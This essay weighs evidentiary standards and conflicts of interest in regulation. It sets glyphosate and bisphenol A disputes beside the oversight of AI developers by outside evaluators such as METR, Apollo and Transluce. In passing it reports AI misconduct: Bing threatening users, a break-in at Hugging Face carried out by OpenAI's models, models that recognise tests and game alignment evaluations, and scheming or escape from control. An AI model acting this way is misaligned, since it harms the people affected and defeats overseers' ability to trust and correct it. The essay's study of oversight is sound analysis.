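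FSANZ did better in this respect. It said that testing animals given food-grade powder for mutations and chromosome damage would help confirm its verdict on titanium dioxide. An AI company could similarly commit to treating a model as dangerous if, say, it made novices twice as successful at a particular laboratory task. Some vagueness may be justified, because a detailed description of a dangerous task could help an attacker, but a company can publish the threshold without those details.

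### How much evidence AI laws need

Governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they restrict AI. In 2024, 17 researchers called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy and argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks.

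Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. A government that waits for strong evidence will tend to act on the risks that are easiest to study, which may not be the worst ones. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence.

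To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. In food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation will give governments better evidence.

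In *Smokescreen*, written for general readers, Hiscott (2025) similarly argues that if our best theories predict a risk, that should be enough to justify a thorough investigation. The formula supports this, since an unnecessary investigation usually does much less harm than an unnecessary ban.

However, Casper and colleagues make process regulation look less burdensome than it is. They call the burden of extra paperwork practically negligible compared with AI's many risks to society. They should compare it only with the risk that the paperwork would remove, which might be small, because registering a model makes it safer only if somebody uses the information.

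In July 2025 the 17 researchers and three others published a longer case for evidence-based policy in *Science*. They acknowledged that industries had misused calls for evidence, and argued that governments should not wait idly for more. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues had proposed several of the same measures five months earlier, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

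They differ more in emphasis. The *Science* article recommends that governments focus on marginal risk and on measures supported by good evidence, such as strengthening defences that would be useful even without AI. For example, better checks by companies that sell biological materials would also hinder attackers who never use a chatbot. Such measures have a low C1 because they do some good even if the alarm about AI is false. But they will not help much against a danger that comes mainly from AI itself, such as a system that escapes its developer's control. To address that kind of danger, a government may have to act on weaker evidence or accept a greater chance of acting too late.

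The article also recommends "if-then" rules, in which governments decide in advance how they will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Deciding in advance would also expose disagreements about the downsides of acting or not acting before anyone knows which side the results will favour.

Rules that produce evidence still take time to work. The European Commission asked for data on titanium dioxide in January 2017, and companies promised the rat study for June 2020. People went on eating it in the meantime, and the study answered the question about reproduction but not the one about DNA. A wait of more than three years would be far too long for AI, because most participants in the Active Site trial were using outdated models before the trial finished.

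## Check who paid and who gained in the chemical disputes

The European Commission asked for a rat study of titanium dioxide, and manufacturers paid for it. This is normal in chemical regulation, so it matters whether results depend on who pays.

The results of studies on bisphenol A differed according to who funded them. By the end of 2004, scientists had published 115 animal studies of low doses, meaning doses below the lowest that regulators then recognised as harmful. In *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 94 that reported significant effects. Vom Saal reported in *Low-dose BPA* (2005) that 94 of the 104 government-funded studies (90%) found an effect, and none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

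Luck can't explain this. If funding made no difference, the chance that all 11 industry studies would be among the 21 that found nothing is

(21/115) × (20/114) × … × (11/105) ≈ 1 in 2 billion.

The effect of funding is much smaller in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about

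60 × 1.27 ≈ 76

of every 100 company-funded studies would do so.

The Cochrane reviewers looked for poor methods that might explain the difference and found none. Company-funded studies were better at concealing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so the results are worth reading before the conclusions.

Some comparisons show larger differences but are less reliable. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Because the first group has only four reviews, the true ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable results could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

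Industry funding does not always produce more favourable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in those without industry funding. This may be because companies want to know whether a drug works before they pay for expensive human trials. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the other 28.

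### Different funders pay for different studies

Defenders of the bisphenol A studies reply that industry and governments funded different kinds of research. Companies mostly fund guideline studies, which follow a protocol that regulators have approved and use many animals. Governments mostly fund exploratory studies, in which university scientists look for new effects, often with few animals. Hengstler, Foth and colleagues (2011), in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, call it "naive" to attribute the difference in results to bias without considering the kinds of study each funded.

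Hengstler and colleagues cite an experiment from vom Saal's own laboratory, which found enlarged prostates in mice exposed to bisphenol A in the womb. The experiment used only about seven mice at each dose, and two teams that repeated it with more animals could not reproduce the result. Hengstler and colleagues also blame chance findings and journals' preference for positive results.

False positives could in principle account for even a 90% success rate. If researchers made 45 independent comparisons in each study of a harmless chemical, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result would be

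1 − 0.95<sup>45</sup> ≈ 90%.

But guideline studies also measure many things, so they should produce stray positive results too. Chance would explain the gap only if their authors dismissed such results more readily, or if many exploratory studies that found nothing were never published.

Guideline studies that industry did not fund offer a better way to separate the effect of the funder from the effect of the design. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (Tyl, 2009) describes one, a two-generation rat study that Japan's health ministry funded. The study found no effects at any dose up to 200 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. This supports the argument about design, although one study cannot show how much of the gap design explains.

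Researchers can influence a result through their choice of study design. Vom Saal and Hughes objected that many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat unsuitable for detecting oestrogen-like effects. Tyl and Hengstler's group disagree, citing experiments in which the strain did respond to oestrogens.

Rules about study design can also favour one funder, even if they don't mention funding. According to *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, the FDA examined eight animal studies that had found harm from low doses and dismissed seven. Its reasons included unclear methods, fewer than three doses and fewer than ten replicates. These requirements are sensible, but university laboratories can seldom afford to meet them. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* criticises agencies for basing their assurances about bisphenol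 A mainly on a few industry-funded studies.

Almost everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Vom Saal and Tyl were defending their own experiments, and two of Hengstler's co-authors worked for drug companies.

### The retracted review of glyphosate

In 2000 three scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". None of them worked for Monsanto, which made Roundup. The journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the review in November 2025, after other papers had cited it more than 600 times.

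The evidence against it came from lawsuits over Roundup. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an internal email in which a Monsanto employee suggested that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

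That email dates from 2015, so the employee might have misremembered. Better evidence is an email from May 2000, in which a Monsanto official thanked seven colleagues for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* reproduces the message. Carey Gillam, who wrote the article, has been a spokesperson for a group that campaigns against pesticides, but the email's wording does not depend on her opinions.

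The glyphosate paper disclosed some of Monsanto's involvement. Nestle (2026), in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*, reprints the acknowledgements, in which the authors thank Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions" to estimates of exposure and for "many other discussions", and say they had full access to the company's studies. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, considers this an appropriate disclosure. But readers would not have guessed from it that Monsanto employees might have written part of the text.

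The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, was cautious in the retraction notice, writing that employees "may have contributed" to the writing and that the authors "may have received" undisclosed payment. Nestle goes further, writing that the editors seem convinced the authors "were paid to write the paper". Van den Berg also objected that the conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to the editor's questions.

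The emails had been public since 2017. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained directly until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked for a retraction in July 2025.

### The request to reverse the retraction

In July 2026, 66 scientists, many of them toxicologists, called the retraction "censorship" and asked the journal to reverse it. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, emphasise that van den Berg identified no fraud or scientific error. They explain that other companies owned the missing cancer studies, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that the review disclosed this limit. Later reviewers who saw those studies reached similar conclusions. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found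 no evidence that he had broken its rules.

Their explanation of the missing studies is persuasive and weakens one of van den Berg's reasons. The lack of a proven error matters less. Reviewers have to judge which studies to trust, and readers gave this review extra weight because its reviewers seemed independent. If Monsanto employees wrote it, readers were misled about its independence even if every sentence was accurate.

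On authorship, Borgert and colleagues discuss the 2015 emails but not the one from 2000. But they make a fair complaint that van den Berg apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists named in the review, who could have said who wrote what.

In the editorial, ten of the 66 signatories disclose ties related to glyphosate in the past five years, such as employment, consulting or work on legal and regulatory cases. One of them is the lead author, Christopher Borgert, who took part in such cases on behalf of parties with a possible interest in glyphosate. The disclosures list signatories only by their initials, and "AF" fits two of them.

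The other 56 declare nothing, although they include an employee of Dow Chemical and an executive of a trade association for cleaning products. The editorial lists both affiliations. Neither person necessarily has an interest in glyphosate, but their employers have an interest in how journals treat research done with companies, which is one of the editorial's main concerns.

Three signatories also helped write papers that the editorial cites as support for the 2000 review. Helmut Greim was the lead author of a 2015 review, and Colin Berry and Keith Solomon co-wrote a 2016 paper by what the editorial calls "four independent expert panels". Williams was the lead author of the 2016 paper, which was corrected in 2018. According to Retraction Watch, three of Williams's glyphosate papers were corrected that year because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's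 involvement.

### Christopher Portier's work for plaintiffs' lawyers

People who think glyphosate is dangerous can have a financial stake too. *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* by a critic of IARC, reports that Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist, chaired the IARC committee that made glyphosate a priority for review, then attended the review as an invited specialist. Two weeks after IARC published its verdict, he signed a contract to advise a law firm that was suing Monsanto over Roundup.

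IARC says its rules bar invited specialists from the evaluation, so Portier had no vote on "probably carcinogenic". Portier says the work on glyphosate litigation began only after the review, which fits the dates in the essay. The 2016 commentary defending IARC, which Portier wrote with 93 colleagues, also disclosed Portier's work for a law firm.

Portier signed the contract after the verdict, so it could have influenced the verdict only if he had expected the work, and the essay gives no evidence that he did. IARC's rule still leaves some room for influence, because a specialist without a vote can persuade people who have one. Portier's later publications came after the contract, which could have influenced them, so readers should check their statistics as carefully as they would check those in a paper from Monsanto.

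More broadly, the essay criticizes IARC for watching for ties to industry but ignoring bias against industry. IARC could partly address this by asking its experts about work for lawyers and campaign groups, and making them wait before accepting work connected with a chemical they have just reviewed.

### How an interest can affect a verdict

A funder can influence a verdict without anyone falsifying data. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports the Cochrane reviewers' list of ways this can happen, from how researchers frame the question to how they describe the results. Interests can also affect which studies an expert body sees, who interprets them and what happens after the verdict.

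Companies pay for most of the tests that pesticide regulators require, so they have some choice of laboratory, animals and doses. They often keep the full results confidential, as they did with glyphosate.

A review can be out of date by the time it is published. The American Plastics Council paid for a review by the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis that called the evidence for low-dose effects of bisphenol A "very weak". The review covered only 19 studies, and vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol A*, say that it came out two and a half years after it was written. By then there were about six times as many studies.

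Publication delays can also help the other side. The chair of IARC's glyphosate group was a senior investigator on the Agricultural Health Study, which followed 54,000 people who applied pesticides. The essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that this scientist would have known of newer results showing no significant increase in lymphoma. The researchers did not publish those results until 2018, so IARC's rules excluded them from its 2015 review. Such a rule gives researchers some control over what a panel can consider.

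The choice of panel members matters for regulators as well as for IARC. The chair of the 2016 WHO panel that cleared glyphosate also chaired the board of the International Life Sciences Institute, whose European branch had received more than $1 million from Monsanto and a pesticide trade association.

Monsanto's part in the 2000 review matters because whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else has to argue against. Critics have raised a similar concern about IARC. A Reuters journalist who compared drafts of its chapter on animal studies found that later versions put more emphasis on results suggesting cancer. The changes alone don't show bias, since people often revise a draft after discussing it, but IARC could have eased some of the suspicion by publishing its reasons for them.

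An interested party can also challenge a verdict after a body has announced it. Bayer faces thousands of lawsuits over Roundup, and juries have awarded billions of dollars in damages. In December 2025 the US government urged the Supreme Court to hear an appeal that Bayer hoped would help end them. Hagstrom's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* explains the government's argument that EPA had approved Roundup's labels without a cancer warning, so Bayer could not add one without the agency's permission. EPA's finding that glyphosate is "not likely" to cause cancer is therefore worth a great deal of money to Bayer. Parties other than companies also go to court, and in one such case in 2022 judges threw out part of EPA's glyphosate decision.

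### Remove the source and look again

A conflict of interest may be real without explaining why two bodies disagree. A reviewer can test whether it does by removing the suspect source, along with anything that depends on it, and seeing whether the verdict still stands. The reviewer can then check whether bodies without the same stake reach the same verdict.

The regulators' verdicts on glyphosate seem to hold without the 2000 review. Health Canada says its conclusion is unaffected because it had evaluated the original data itself. EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment. EPA says it has "never relied on this specific article", although The New Lede reports that one EPA assessment cites it. All three have a reason to deny that Monsanto misled them, but EFSA's answer is supported by the EU assessors' file, which included company studies that Williams, Kroes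 and Munro never saw.

The retracted review therefore probably doesn't explain why regulators disagree with IARC today. It may still have done harm by influencing what scientists thought worth investigating, since Kaurov and Oreskes found that it was among the most cited 0.1% of papers on glyphosate. The regulators could also be wrong for other reasons, so this doesn't show that glyphosate is safe.

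The test becomes more revealing when it removes more:

| What to remove | Effect on the regulators' verdicts | Effect on IARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 2000 review | Little or none | None, since IARC disagreed with it |
| All company-funded rodent studies | They lose most of their evidence that glyphosate does not cause cancer in animals | It loses its "sufficient" evidence of cancer in animals |
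| Portier's later publications | None | None, though IARC loses a prominent defence |

Someone who distrusts all company studies can't simply side with IARC, because its animal evidence also came from company studies. Without those studies, IARC would have to rely on the studies of people and of DNA damage. The Ramazzini Institute's new rat study would help IARC's case today, but it had not yet been published in 2015.

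Health Canada, EFSA and ECHA do not sell glyphosate, and they agree that it is unlikely to cause cancer. This makes it less plausible that money alone explains their verdict. But all three relied heavily on the same company studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

The test gives a clearer result for the bisphenol A limits. EFSA and BfR are public agencies that don't make plastic, yet their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Most of that gap comes from which health effect each agency based its limit on, and anyone can examine that choice without knowing who paid for the studies.

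## Check who pays, who grants access and who can edit in AI evaluation

Few AI assessors have as little stake in their findings as the agencies that set limits for bisphenol A. Developers test their own products, and outside evaluators usually need a developer's permission to get more access to a model than customers have. Government institutes often belong to departments that also want the industry to grow.

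### Who has a stake in the verdict

A developer that finds its own model too dangerous may have to delay a product it has spent heavily to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has often accepted such costs. His examples include strict filters on biological questions, a delay to the model Mythos and support for a California safety law (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, agrees that these steps were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

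Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This may be true, but it makes the company's motives hard to infer from its behaviour, because releasing a stronger model would both bring in revenue and fit Anthropic's theory of how to make AI safer.

METR, an independent evaluator, doesn't take funding from the leading AI companies, but it depends on them for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have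 to step aside.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's models carried out, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and Curi gives no evidence that anyone expected the appointment earlier. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models. That is a good reason to let such people do the work, but readers still need to know about their ties.

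Critics also object that some evaluators are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could kill everyone. That belief might make an evaluator too alarmed, while friendship with a company's staff, which critics also complain about, might make it too lenient. Someone who makes both complaints should explain which error they expect in a particular verdict.

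Government institutes can have conflicting jobs. The parent agency of the US institute, CAISI, has an official mission to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, and the department that runs the UK institute tries to attract investment in technology. Such an institute might go easy on domestic companies or be especially hard on foreign ones. Its staff do draw public salaries whatever they find, but a US government tester also needs the companies' cooperation, because the White House's AI framework is voluntary. A White House official, defending this approach, told Curi that the companies have the most expertise.

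### Why bias could run in either direction

An AI company might gain from a test that makes its model look dangerous, because customers pay for some of the same abilities that attackers want. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser is a serious hazard and also a very good security product. A plastics company, by contrast, gains nothing from a study that makes bisphenol A look potent.

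According to Curi, parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of marketing, including the scores that companies publish for coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has an interest in criticizing other people's tests.

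A developer probably profits most when its model is judged to be both extraordinarily capable and under the company's control. It could therefore be tempted to exaggerate the hazard and understate the risk in the same document. OpenAI's announcement of Astra contained both verdicts. That doesn't make either verdict wrong, but someone who suspects bias should check them separately, looking for an inflated test result behind the first and an overrated safeguard behind the second.

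The dispute over Anthropic's research speed is even harder to interpret. A figure below two kept the company under its threshold, while a figure above two might have impressed investors. The higher figure would also have strengthened Amodei's case for slowing down, since Brinsa reports that in September Amodei named AI's growing role in building its successors as a leading concern. Anthropic chose the lower description, but no one could have predicted that from its interests alone.

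Evaluators also have reasons to overstate or understate the danger. Their work attracts more attention and money if people think AI is dangerous, but if they antagonise a developer, they may lose access to its models.

Verdicts that are inconvenient for the body announcing them are worth looking for, because they deserve some extra trust. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of one catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low". Such an admission deserves less trust if the company could expect a small concession to make the rest of its report more believable.

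### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

The risk that Anthropic raised to "low" was catastrophe caused by misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 20 October 2026, three METR staff members assessed that verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

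The five questions show how a journalist could accurately write either that METR had endorsed Anthropic's verdict or that METR had found the report seriously inadequate.

Anthropic and METR both addressed the same main question, how likely the models of mid-July were to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR also judged whether Anthropic's report was good enough to establish the answer. A reviewer can agree with a report's conclusion and still find that the report doesn't establish it.

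METR's reviewers and readers of Anthropic's public report had different evidence. The review, which Jurkovic and colleagues describe as "relatively lightweight", relied solely on the internal version of the report, without the deeper access that Anthropic later gave METR. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring and unable to discover why.

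They differed most in how they weighed the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that undetected, severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Others concern misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and whether safeguards would stop a misaligned model in time.

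METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Abilities are likely to improve with the next model, so METR's reason could stop applying much sooner than Anthropic's.

An invented example shows how far apart two assessors with the same verdict can be. Suppose that both calculate the risk as the chance that a model is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The first assessor trusts the alignment training and the second relies on weak abilities:

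- First assessor: 1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01%
- Second assessor: 20% × 0.5% × 10% = 0.01%

Now a stronger model arrives, and both agree that it would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were misaligned and nothing stopped it:

- First assessor: 1% × 50% × 10% = 0.05%
- Second assessor: 20% × 50% × 10% = 1%

They agreed completely about the old model and now differ by a factor of 20, though neither has changed their views on alignment or safeguards.

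Another reason for caution is that Anthropic combines four weaker lines of evidence to conclude that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". These are experience with its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

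Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose that each line of evidence would look equally reassuring 30% of the time if the model were in fact misaligned. The chance that all four would look reassuring is then

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.8%.

If all four could fail for the same reason, the chance might stay close to 30%. One shared reason could be evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. Experience with earlier models would also be misleading if those models had recognised that they were being tested.

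The verdict drawn from METR's opinion depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's report failed if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence, but critics also failed if they had to show that the danger was substantial, because METR's best guess was that it was low. METR was also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk, and as with the Active Site trial, a reassuring result means little if the method was unlikely to reveal a problem.

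Anthropic assessed its own models and could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and did not change its conclusions. In this case, Anthropic's power to veto the review did not stop METR from publishing harsh criticism.

The same veto would have made a favourable review less informative. Suppose that 100 reviews under such terms would contain 70 favourable ones and 30 critical ones, and that developers would veto half of the critical ones. The public would see 85 reviews, of which

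15 / 85 ≈ 18%

were critical, instead of 30%. Each published review could be completely honest.

If we removed the suspect source, as in the glyphosate dispute, METR would lose Anthropic's report and have no basis for judging the unpublished details of the company's monitoring or training. It would still know something about what the models could do, because it runs its own tests of ability. METR relied most on those abilities in its verdict, and they were also what it could check most easily without Anthropic.

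METR (2026) had reached a similarly split opinion in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more experiments. It also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that evaluation awareness had affected the results. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

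That last reason can't support a verdict on a model before release.

### METR's employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company should give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and workspace.

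Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that under the new terms Anthropic can no longer veto publication of METR's findings, although it can still require some redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish. SecureBio's work with the company is worth remembering when reading SecureBio's studies of biological risk.

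Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research speed, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. The operational part is more doubtful, because people who work in a company's offices on its equipment depend on it every day. Any evaluator who wants inside access has this problem to some extent.

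Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Staffing is another weakness. For the study of research speed, METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. That comes to

2.5 × 11 ≈ 28 weeks of one person's work,

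or a little over half a year, to understand how one of the world's largest AI companies does its research.

Deeper access gave METR much better information, but the public did not always benefit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the November study later that year, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them.

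Outsiders could not reach their own verdict from what remained. One published measurement used an index of benchmark scores, and METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9.

Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but it is also a commercial reason, since companies don't want to help their rivals. Readers who can't see the redacted passages can't tell the two reasons apart.

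METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check it, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

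Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor checks accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model might do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop good standards if they must rely on opaque judgements. This argument is inconvenient for Cotra's employer, METR, which gains influence when people trust its private judgement.

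Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face may have an interest here because it is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there as well. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are known mainly for testing AI systems, and Goodfire studies the systems' internal workings.

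The terms differ from Anthropic's, and from one assessor to another:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Redact some information, but not veto |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Redact confidential information |
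| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Redact non-public information and block results about internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research usefully limits what OpenAI can redact. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But the agreement also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

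In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo found the gap in the system's records, it could report the gap. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumors, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can report what employees say.

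Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training meant to prevent models from scheming against their developers. That experience should help its staff know where to look, but it could also make them slower to criticise methods they helped to examine.

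Transluce is unusually open about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff, and each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

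Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This gap is serious because the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so directors could act on a danger that the public never hears about. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that such assessments cannot replace other kinds of transparency.

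METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It may set its own priorities there. Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting, since it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire could hope for another offer.

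Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values talking to employees because they can tell evaluators what they are missing. Evaluators who see only the documents they request may not find out which others they need.

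OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom the company has not approved in advance. These are reasonable answers for a pilot, but OpenAI still decides how quickly access improves, and it has already delivered less than Altman promised.

### How companies respond to outside findings

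Even a well-informed and independent evaluator may have little effect. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what companies did after outsiders reported problems. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluations from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings and classified 211 as unfavourable results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard.

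Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company took a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and said that it was responding to the finding.

It would be wrong to conclude that companies ignored the other 86%. A company might fix a flaw quietly to avoid telling attackers about it, or might already have been working on the problem. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 undocumented cases, they would have responded to

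25 + 77 = 102 of 179 findings, or 57%.

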